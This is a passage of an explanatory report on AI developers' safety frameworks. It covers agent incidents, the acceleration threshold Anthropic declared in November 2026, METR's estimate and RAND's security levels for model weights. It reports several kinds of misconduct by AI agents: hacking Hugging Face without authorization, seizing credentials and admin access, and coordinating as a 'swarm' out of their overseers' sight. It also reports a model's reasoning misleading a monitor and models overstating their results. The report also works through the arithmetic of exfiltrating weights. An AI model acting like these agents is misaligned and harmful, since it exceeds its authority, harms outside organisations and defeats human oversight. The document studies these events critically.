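None of the public accounts credits a framework threshold with catching these incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, a routine security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and Anthropic looked for incidents because of OpenAI's announcement.

One reason is that many of the rules apply to release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for a model at Critical. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind the Hugging Face incident, and at that point the company had not rated any model Critical or warned that one might be. The model was capable enough to break into another company, but it fell between High and Critical, so the framework did not require safeguards during its development.

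The tests themselves added to the danger. Developers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the model has the fewest restrictions when they measure its dangerous abilities. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but did not use it on these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

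Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers internal use, so it doesn't have the same gap. It did not help here because it is about high-stakes settings, and a practice hacking exercise at an outside partner looks low-stakes. The company's audits before release also gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that could not be solved within its boundaries and contained conflicting signs of whether it was real.

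In its August statement, OpenAI said that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The most important change was to monitoring, which OpenAI now requires whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. The rule applies because of a model's general ability, whether or not the model has reached a threshold in any risk domain, and it takes effect long before release. It fits the events of July better than anything in the existing framework.

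OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. It used the existing one to rate Astra Critical for cyber on September 1. At the end of September, in its guidelines on safety cases, OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it described protections for three stages: research, use by its own staff and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. These changes are substantial, but the public has separate announcements instead of a single rule for which models need which protections.

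OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for legal requirements such as those in the EU's AI Act, has a formal category for loss of control and covers some internal use of models. But OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach, so the lack of such a category there still matters.

### Recklessness or early loss of control

Many people who have studied the incidents think the models were doing an assigned task too aggressively. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had a goal beyond its assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents were also trying to pass a test, at least at first. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and pointed to security basics that have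 mattered for decades.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raises the possibility that the disclosures were partly marketing, and says that the attacks would not have happened without prompting. The second claim is true only in the sense that the developers told the models to hack something. Because of those instructions, Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them wrote that doing so was probably unauthorized.

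OpenAI takes the more alarming view, calling the incident a "warning shot" and saying that models with today's capabilities could already cause loss-of-control incidents. Its strongest evidence is that some agents using the message board stopped working on their own tasks and instead tried to get access and passwords for the group, which they called a "swarm". They divided up the work and took instructions from each other. OpenAI had not designed this group, and removing the message board stopped it only temporarily.

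The Hugging Face incident fell just short of a loss of control, if that means people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. OpenAI began shutting down the runs once it understood what was happening. But by then almost ten weeks had passed since the first message, and for most of that time the people who could have stopped the agents did not know there was anything to stop. In September, OpenAI knew about the problem within 15 minutes but still needed more than two hours to stop it.

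The first reading better explains why the models acted as they did. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can become hard to control without a hidden goal if it has a task it can't finish honestly, enough skill to get past the barriers around it and a habit of explaining away reasons to stop. That habit can also undermine monitoring. Anthropic tested its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on the records of its own incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 attack, the most serious of the four, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the whole thing as a simulation.

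## AI-accelerated AI research: Anthropic's threshold decision of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its framework's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A prospectus is a document that companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

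The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the same threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two statements don't conflict, since the system card covers one model, while the prospectus covers Anthropic's expectations for its research as a whole.

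Anthropic's account changed within about two weeks. In its first filing, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it admitted that this had already happened and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

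### Why a danger that harms no one directly is on the list

Developers track faster AI research because it affects the other dangers, though it does no direct harm itself. The simplest effect is that it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a developer expects that in two years it will have a model that can help design new pathogens, and it needs 18 months to prepare safeguards and warn governments. It has six months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of research, the model arrives after one year, six months before the safeguards are ready. Faster AI research doesn't by itself speed up vaccine production or legislation. Research on safeguards might speed up too, but nobody knows whether it would keep pace.

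Faster research is also harder for people to oversee. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it relies more on Claude. Its policy also covers a worse possibility, in which AI systems that are good at deception do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Anthropic wants developers in that position to consider whether AI has manipulated much of the key evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another for weeks before the company's leaders knew, even though people still did much of the research there.

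OpenAI gave similar reasons when it separated AI research from its old autonomy category in 2025. It worried that research could accelerate in a way that would be hard to track and might outpace its methods of finding and reducing new risks. Google describes the danger as a loss of society's ability to manage AI risks from misuse, misaligned models or wider social change.

Besides AI research, Anthropic's threshold formally includes research in energy, robotics and weapons, where sudden progress could upset the balance of power between countries. For now the company assesses only AI research, because models are probably strongest there and their effect is easier to measure.

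### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic's models can meet its threshold in either of two ways. One is the replacement test, under which they must be able to do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this.

To meet the pace test, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. It compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

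Anthropic's policy includes an example of what doubling means. In a normal year, a developer might use 3 times as much computing power and make its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. Because each year's gain multiplies the last, the total is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because more productive researchers can improve algorithms sooner but can't make chips arrive any faster. If computing power still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for an 81-fold overall gain, which means three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would give a 9-fold improvement in algorithms and a 27-fold gain overall, which is only 1.5 times the normal rate of progress.

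Doubling productivity might not even double the pace of algorithmic progress, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If the pace rose with the square root of productivity, for example, doubling productivity would produce an overall gain of about 14-fold, or 1.2 times the normal rate. Researchers would have to be nine times as productive to meet the pace test. The square root is only an assumption, but productivity would have to more than double to meet the test whenever computing power matters and grows no faster than before.

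A company therefore can't just ask its employees how much faster they work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for relying on a staff survey that mostly captures impressions and isn't clearly tied to any particular measure of uplift. It urges companies that use such figures to publish the reasoning that connects them to overall progress, or let outsiders review it privately.

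### METR's estimate

Five days before Anthropic's announcement, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up a developer's research. Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the work overlapped with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's appeal for the industry to slow down.

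Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the study, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

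The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's comparison showed that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

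The result depends heavily on how one analyzes the data. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's models are also running out of room to improve on many of the benchmarks.

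METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

The 80 percent figure matters because the pace test compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without AI. If the current pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, and the current pace is about 1.6 times that. On this reading, the acceleration is large but below the threshold at METR's central figures, and would just reach it at the top of METR's range. That would help explain why Anthropic relied on expected progress.

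METR also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

Readers must take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models, so it covers the subject on which Anthropic based its decision five days later. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

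Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would increase the danger the threshold is meant to address. But the redactions also suit a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, a possible conflict of interest, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

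### Anthropic's risk reports of February and August

Anthropic had discussed the same threshold in two earlier risk reports, and METR found problems with both. The February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the results of a staff survey. In its May review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its wording could have affected the answers, and METR's own research had shown that people are poor judges of AI's effect on their work. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before fully automating it.

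The August report covered models as of July 15. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but estimated it at less than twofold. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought AI had been important in sustaining the faster pace since.

The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that an overall figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

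This criticism is fair. No one can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, the threshold Anthropic had set. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was comfortably below the threshold, when its own staff thought they might have crossed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

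### Less acceleration at Google DeepMind and in Epoch AI's test

Other evidence from the same autumn points to a smaller effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant "end-to-end acceleration" of AI research in October. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of producing a better model, so faster coding counts only if it leads to a better model sooner. The report found that AI was automating parts of the work but that people were still involved.

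According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. But Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed after October, since Google released several models that autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely. The October report is better evidence because Google supported it with measurements, but it describes only one moment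 in a fast-moving year.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Neither came close, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method.

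These results are strong evidence that the models fell far short of the replacement test, since inventing training methods is a central part of a research scientist's job. They are much weaker evidence about the pace test, because a model that can't think of a new method may still write the code for a human researcher's ten best ideas in an afternoon. METR attributes the acceleration to people working with AI, not to AI working alone, so its findings are compatible with Epoch AI's.

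Google's finding is harder to reconcile with METR's. The two companies may be moving at different speeds, or their indexes may measure different things. METR's estimate is 1.4 when other developers' models are included, so the gap between the companies may be smaller than it looks.

### Limits from computing power and experiments

The main argument against runaway acceleration is that researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. A project might take ten weeks, four for programming and six for training runs. Even if AI reduced the programming time to nothing, the project would still take six weeks, making it about 1.7 times as fast.

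AI can partly get around this limit. It might catch a mistake before an expensive run begins, choose more promising experiments, or get the same information from smaller ones. It could then shorten the six weeks as well as the four.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. This would hold under all the standard economic models Kwa considered, but Kwa's colleagues dispute the conclusion.

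In a discussion of Kwa's argument, one reader considered the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every project needs a fixed amount of programming and a fixed amount of other work. If programming used to take half of researchers' time, then even instant programming could only double the amount of code. Because the increase was 8-fold, people must be writing more code for each project, and some of it may be worth very little. Another commenter said they could test more product ideas but found good ones only about as often as before.

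METR's findings also weigh against a strict limit, since Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, and a year is a short time for a limit to appear.

The argument from computing power is therefore a weak reason to doubt a doubling, but a better one to doubt much larger increases. Faster programming could account for most of a doubling in the ten-week project, but making the work five times as fast would require AI to change how researchers do experiments.

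### How the three companies' thresholds compare

OpenAI and Google each have two thresholds for AI research. Like Anthropic's tests, these thresholds distinguish AI that speeds up research from AI that can take it over, but the companies set them at different levels.

| | Threshold | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
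| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | An approved safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use |
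| Google, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | The same, with stronger security |
| Anthropic | The model can replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles | A set of company plans, with no required halt |

OpenAI's High threshold is the easiest to reach because it concerns help to researchers, not the pace of progress, so a model could meet it even if overall progress barely changed. Meeting it also has the lightest consequences. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that High capability in AI research leads only to security controls, and suggests that internal use of such a model should also require safeguards against misalignment. This is sensible, since a model that assists every researcher is unusually well placed to interfere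 with their work.

OpenAI's top threshold, Critical, is much higher than Anthropic's, so Anthropic could announce that it had met its threshold at a pace far too slow to meet OpenAI's. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks. In Anthropic's example, a full year at five times the normal rate would mean a gain of 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold.

Google gives no number for "substantially", so people could disagree about whether 1.4 or 1.9 times the old pace would count. Its acceleration level also applies only after the speed-up has happened, while Anthropic's applies when the company expects one. For full automation, Google and Anthropic differ mainly on cost. A model that could replace every researcher at four times their cost would pass Anthropic's test, but probably not Google's.

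### Judging the danger from a company's own progress

A developer can find out whether its model speeds up AI research by watching its own employees, but this method can't show whether the model helps terrorists. As Google argues, outsiders are unlikely to try harder than the developer to speed up AI research with the model. If the developer's own engineers have not sped up, an outsider probably won't either.

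Results from inside a company also include obstacles that a test leaves out, such as waiting for computing power or getting several teams to agree. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's working methods. A benchmark of one model alone could miss that acceleration entirely.

However, such results come late. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it and may be using the resulting models to build the next ones. OpenAI addresses this by including in its Critical threshold both what it calls a leading indicator (a superhuman research agent) and a lagging one (faster generations of models), while Anthropic instead allows a decision based on expectation.

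A forecast can come early enough to be useful, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not describe them publicly.

Outside tests like Epoch AI's are valuable partly because a developer has a commercial interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the effort fails. An investor might therefore welcome the same announcement that alarms a safety researcher. This is a reason to want the evidence behind the announcement, though it doesn't make the announcement false.

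### What Anthropic had to do

Anthropic's policy lists what the company will do once it meets the threshold:

- carry out ambitious and possibly unconventional research on protecting itself from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or models
- assess Claude's behavior systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings and by trying to defeat its own auditing methods
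- become better at finding jailbreaks in its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined
- report its progress and notable findings, with review by at least one independent outside expert

Anthropic calls complete record-keeping "eyes on everything". It most directly addresses the fear that people will lose track of research done by AI, but it relies on AI to read the records. A misaligned model that could mislead researchers might also mislead the model checking on it.

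The policy sets no deadlines for these measures and does not require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic lists stricter measures only as recommendations for the whole industry. It has promised to delay development if it has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then need a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. That promise probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar ability. In November, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish more reports. Its policy calls for a new risk report at least every six months, so the next one is due by February 2027.

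It is less clear whether the policy's most detailed rules on outside review apply yet. They require a full review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic has concluded crosses this threshold. The reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions and says publicly whether the company withheld too much. But Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model that crosses it, and said that Mythos 5.2 does not. Under a literal reading, the rules could therefore exempt the next report from full review. Anthropic could remove the doubt by treating that report as subject to these rules.

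## Model-weight theft: RAND's security levels and who adopted them

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, sets out a five-level scale for how well an AI developer protects its model weights. The levels range from security that should stop an amateur to security that should stop the most capable states. When the report came out, companies had begun to tie security to dangerous capabilities but had no common way to say how much security they meant.

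Google now states its security recommendations in RAND levels. Anthropic uses the scale for part of its policy, and OpenAI instead ties security to its own High and Critical thresholds. Most of the levels Google and Anthropic call for do not include protection against states, the most capable thieves a developer faces.

### What a thief would get

Most of a developer's safeguards, such as classifiers, account bans, identity checks and monitoring, run on the developer's computers. A thief who copies the weights avoids them and only has to train away the model's refusals. Theft therefore weakens protection in every other risk domain, and the developer can't recall the copy.

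Anthropic's public Fable 5 and restricted Mythos 5, for example, share the same weights, so a thief who took one would have both.

Stealing a model's weights also avoids the cost of training it. RAND's 2024 report cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would need suitable computers and some knowledge of the model's architecture, but RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights.

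### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
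| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also lists measures for each level, and each level includes all the measures of the one below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as encryption and prompt software updates. At SL2, the developer stores the weights only on servers and logs every use of them. SL3 is the first level designed to stop dishonest employees, so even staff who work with the weights can't simply copy them. RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people make copies.

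At SL4, the developer no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and builds four independent layers of defense against flaws known only to attackers. SL5 calls for eight layers and, except when the model is serving users, a network cut off from the outside world. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

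To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It then rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, 4 for crime syndicates and standard state operations, and 5 for top-priority state operations. One unguarded route can be enough to steal the weights, so excellent network security doesn't make up for an employee who takes a bribe.

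The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company's claim to have reached SL4 is therefore much less definite than a claim to have reached SL2. RAND also offers its lists of security measures as suggestions, not as a standard for certification. Google adopts the levels' goals but not the lists, so two companies could both claim SL3 with quite different protections.

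### Slowing the copy down

Model weights are very large, while the text a model produces is small, so a developer can slow theft by capping how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and the cap is 1 megabyte a second, a thief who used the whole connection would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to copy them. The security team would have that long to notice the theft and cut the connection.

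Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that these limits are relatively simple to enforce. Even a loose limit might help, because a thief would have to take over a substantial share of the outgoing traffic. Anthropic has adopted upload limits, according to a summary of a paper by Roy Rinberg and four co-authors.

The thief may not need the whole file, though. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. If the original used 16 bits, the thief could send a quarter of the data and finish in 2.9 days. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the file is at least ten times smaller than the whole, which would cut the time to about 28 hours. If the cap applied to each server separately, a thief who controlled a hundred servers could copy the full terabyte in under three hours.

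For SL4, RAND suggests a much stricter cap, enforced by hardware such as low-bandwidth cables. The data leaving a protected site in a year should total no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, and a full copy would take 20 years. That rate allows only about 260 words of English a second across all the site's users, which is far too little for a popular chatbot. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

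In a discussion of *Text compression can help secure model weights*, one participant estimated that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. A cap on outgoing data that left room for all that text would let a thief take the model in about a day. Another participant objected that every customer's request would have to fail for 24 hours, which someone would surely notice. A more patient thief could use 1 percent of the traffic and finish in about 100 days, so the developer also needs monitoring that can spot a small, steady leak. Compressing the text sent to customers also helps by letting the developer lower the cap.

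Output caps can also slow theft by insiders. RAND suggests that researchers who need flexible access to the weights might each get a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month, with no more than 50 such accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte, while an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months.

A cap on outgoing data does not stop an employee from walking out with a storage drive or abusing the approved procedure for copying weights to a new data center. An attacker might take control of the equipment that enforces the cap, which is why RAND wants it enforced in hardware. An attacker could also misuse the model on the developer's own computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and a cap would not prevent misuse from there.

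### What the developers call for

| | Threshold | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation | SL2+ |
| Google | AI research substantially faster than in the past | SL3 |
| Google | Full automation of AI research teams | SL4 |
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 |
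| Anthropic | Automated research | Roughly SL4 |
| OpenAI | High | Security controls before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Security controls during development as well |

The entries for Google and Anthropic are recommendations for the whole industry.

**Google.** SL2+ is Google's own addition to RAND's scale. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to SL2. These measures might include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and exercises in which experts imitate advanced attackers. RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand the same attackers, so Google seems to want to reduce the risk from them without promising SL3's full protection.

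Google's reasons for stopping at SL2+ differ by domain. For biology, it assumes the likely users could not steal a model. For cyber, it relies on automated defense. For manipulation, it expects harm to develop more slowly and thinks society has ways to defend itself.

For accelerated AI research, Google recommends SL3 because a thief could use the model to build more powerful ones, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. It doesn't go higher because it expects the acceleration to come from many models built into how a company works, so the weights of one model would be worth less. Google recommends SL4 for a model that can do a research team's whole job, despite the harm to innovation. A thief with enough computing power might quickly use such a model to reach abilities far beyond Google's other thresholds, and there might be no effective defense.

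Google can depart from these levels. It may judge its existing security adequate if, for example, that security is at least as strong as what other developers use for similar models. Google also says its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels.

**Anthropic** does not promise to reach SL4 on its own. For both known and novel weapons, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and for automated research it promises ambitious security projects.

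Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that its ASL-3 security must withstand. That month, when it released Claude Opus 4, it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from known weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also thought that few employees could steal a model, so excluding them would not change the risk much.

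The first part of this argument is reasonable, since someone can jailbreak a model without breaking into Anthropic's systems. The second is weaker, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic also relaxed the standard just before applying it for the first time, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the change reflected a better threat model or convenience.

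**OpenAI.** OpenAI requires security controls during development for any model at its Critical threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model. This matters for theft because a model is worth stealing as soon as it works. The strict security that OpenAI required for Astra in August 2026 also applied to all the company's other cyber-related work. When moving paused work to the more secure systems, OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research.

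### Why most thresholds don't cover states

SL3 leaves a model exposed to attacks that are routine for some governments. RAND estimates that each leading cyber power can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop. Google's framework calls for SL4 only when a model can fully automate AI research.

Even SL4 may not be enough for the worst cases. Once a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the company wants developers to make a strong argument that theft won't significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including groups backed by "top-tier states". It expects this to require security roughly in line with SL4. But RAND designed SL4 to defend against such states' standard operations. A model that can automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation, so Anthropic's goal requires SL5 by RAND's definitions.

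Developers have three main replies. The first is that they are often more worried about thieves other than states. A government with its own weapons scientists gains less from a model that teaches beginners to make a known pathogen. This is a good reason to require less security for biological capabilities than for AI research, provided that the state keeps the weights to itself. But it does little to justify SL2+ for a model that finds zero-day flaws, since states would be among the most effective users of such a model.

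The second reply is that strong security slows down ordinary work and can slow safety research too. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings needs full access to the weights, which conflicts with the restrictions RAND suggests for SL3. The experts it consulted also disagreed about whether a company could limit access to a few dozen people or fewer.

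The cost argument justifies delaying the strictest rules, but not the preparation for them. Nevo and colleagues warned in 2024 that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take about five years to develop and install. A developer that starts when its model reaches a threshold will be too late. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, so the security it recommends for the industry at that threshold is already relevant to its own models.

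Developers rarely disclose enough for outsiders to judge how close they are. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. This was the speaker's personal estimate, but it suggests that the gap is large.

The third reply, from Google, is that its recommendations will do little good unless the whole field follows them, because a thief who finds one company well protected can try another. Anthropic makes a similar argument about safeguards in general. The argument is convincing when several companies have equally capable models, but much less so for a company with a clear lead, because a thief can't get an equivalent model anywhere else.

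AI is making theft easier. RAND sorted attackers by people, time and money, and in 2024 it rated the feasibility of finding and exploiting a zero-day flaw at 2 out of 5 for a lone professional and 4 for a crime syndicate. Astra has since broken through a browser's defenses with almost no human help. A lone professional with a model like that might be as dangerous as RAND's ten-person syndicate, and SL2 might no longer stop them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly empower less-resourced attackers and proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Government help makes sense because few companies could resist an operation with a thousand specialists and a billion-dollar budget.

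### Leaks, and copying without theft

By early 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. It cites a Meta language model that leaked in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose leak the press reported in January 2024.

Public cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens, especially when a state is responsible. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. If a state copied a model in 2025 or 2026, the developer might not find out until the model was obsolete.

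A rival can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This takes computing power and usually a decent model to start from, and it produces only an approximation. The imitation may not refuse the requests that the original refuses, since the rival can choose which answers to train on.

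An upload cap doesn't protect against distillation, which uses answers the developer intends to send to customers. RAND suggests limiting each customer's number of requests and looking for suspicious patterns across many accounts. It rated distillation as fairly difficult even for states, at 2 out of 5 for standard operations and 3 for top-priority ones, but its experts were very unsure about attacks specific to AI. In October 2024 Anthropic removed protection against distillation from the security standard for its less dangerous models, saying that these models had not reached a harmful threshold but that distillation was still a concern for more capable ones.

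The ideas behind a model are harder to protect than its weights or its answers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal research insights and proposes a separate five-level scale for securing those insights. An employee can pass on some insights in a brief conversation, which no bandwidth limit can prevent. A rival with enough chips could then use them to train its own model. Weight security is therefore better at keeping a finished model away from criminals than at preserving a company's lead over a well-funded laboratory.

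### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. RAND leaves these models out of its scale because protecting the developer's copy wouldn't keep the weights from anyone. The developer can't take the weights back once they are public, so the decision to publish replaces all later decisions about how to secure them.

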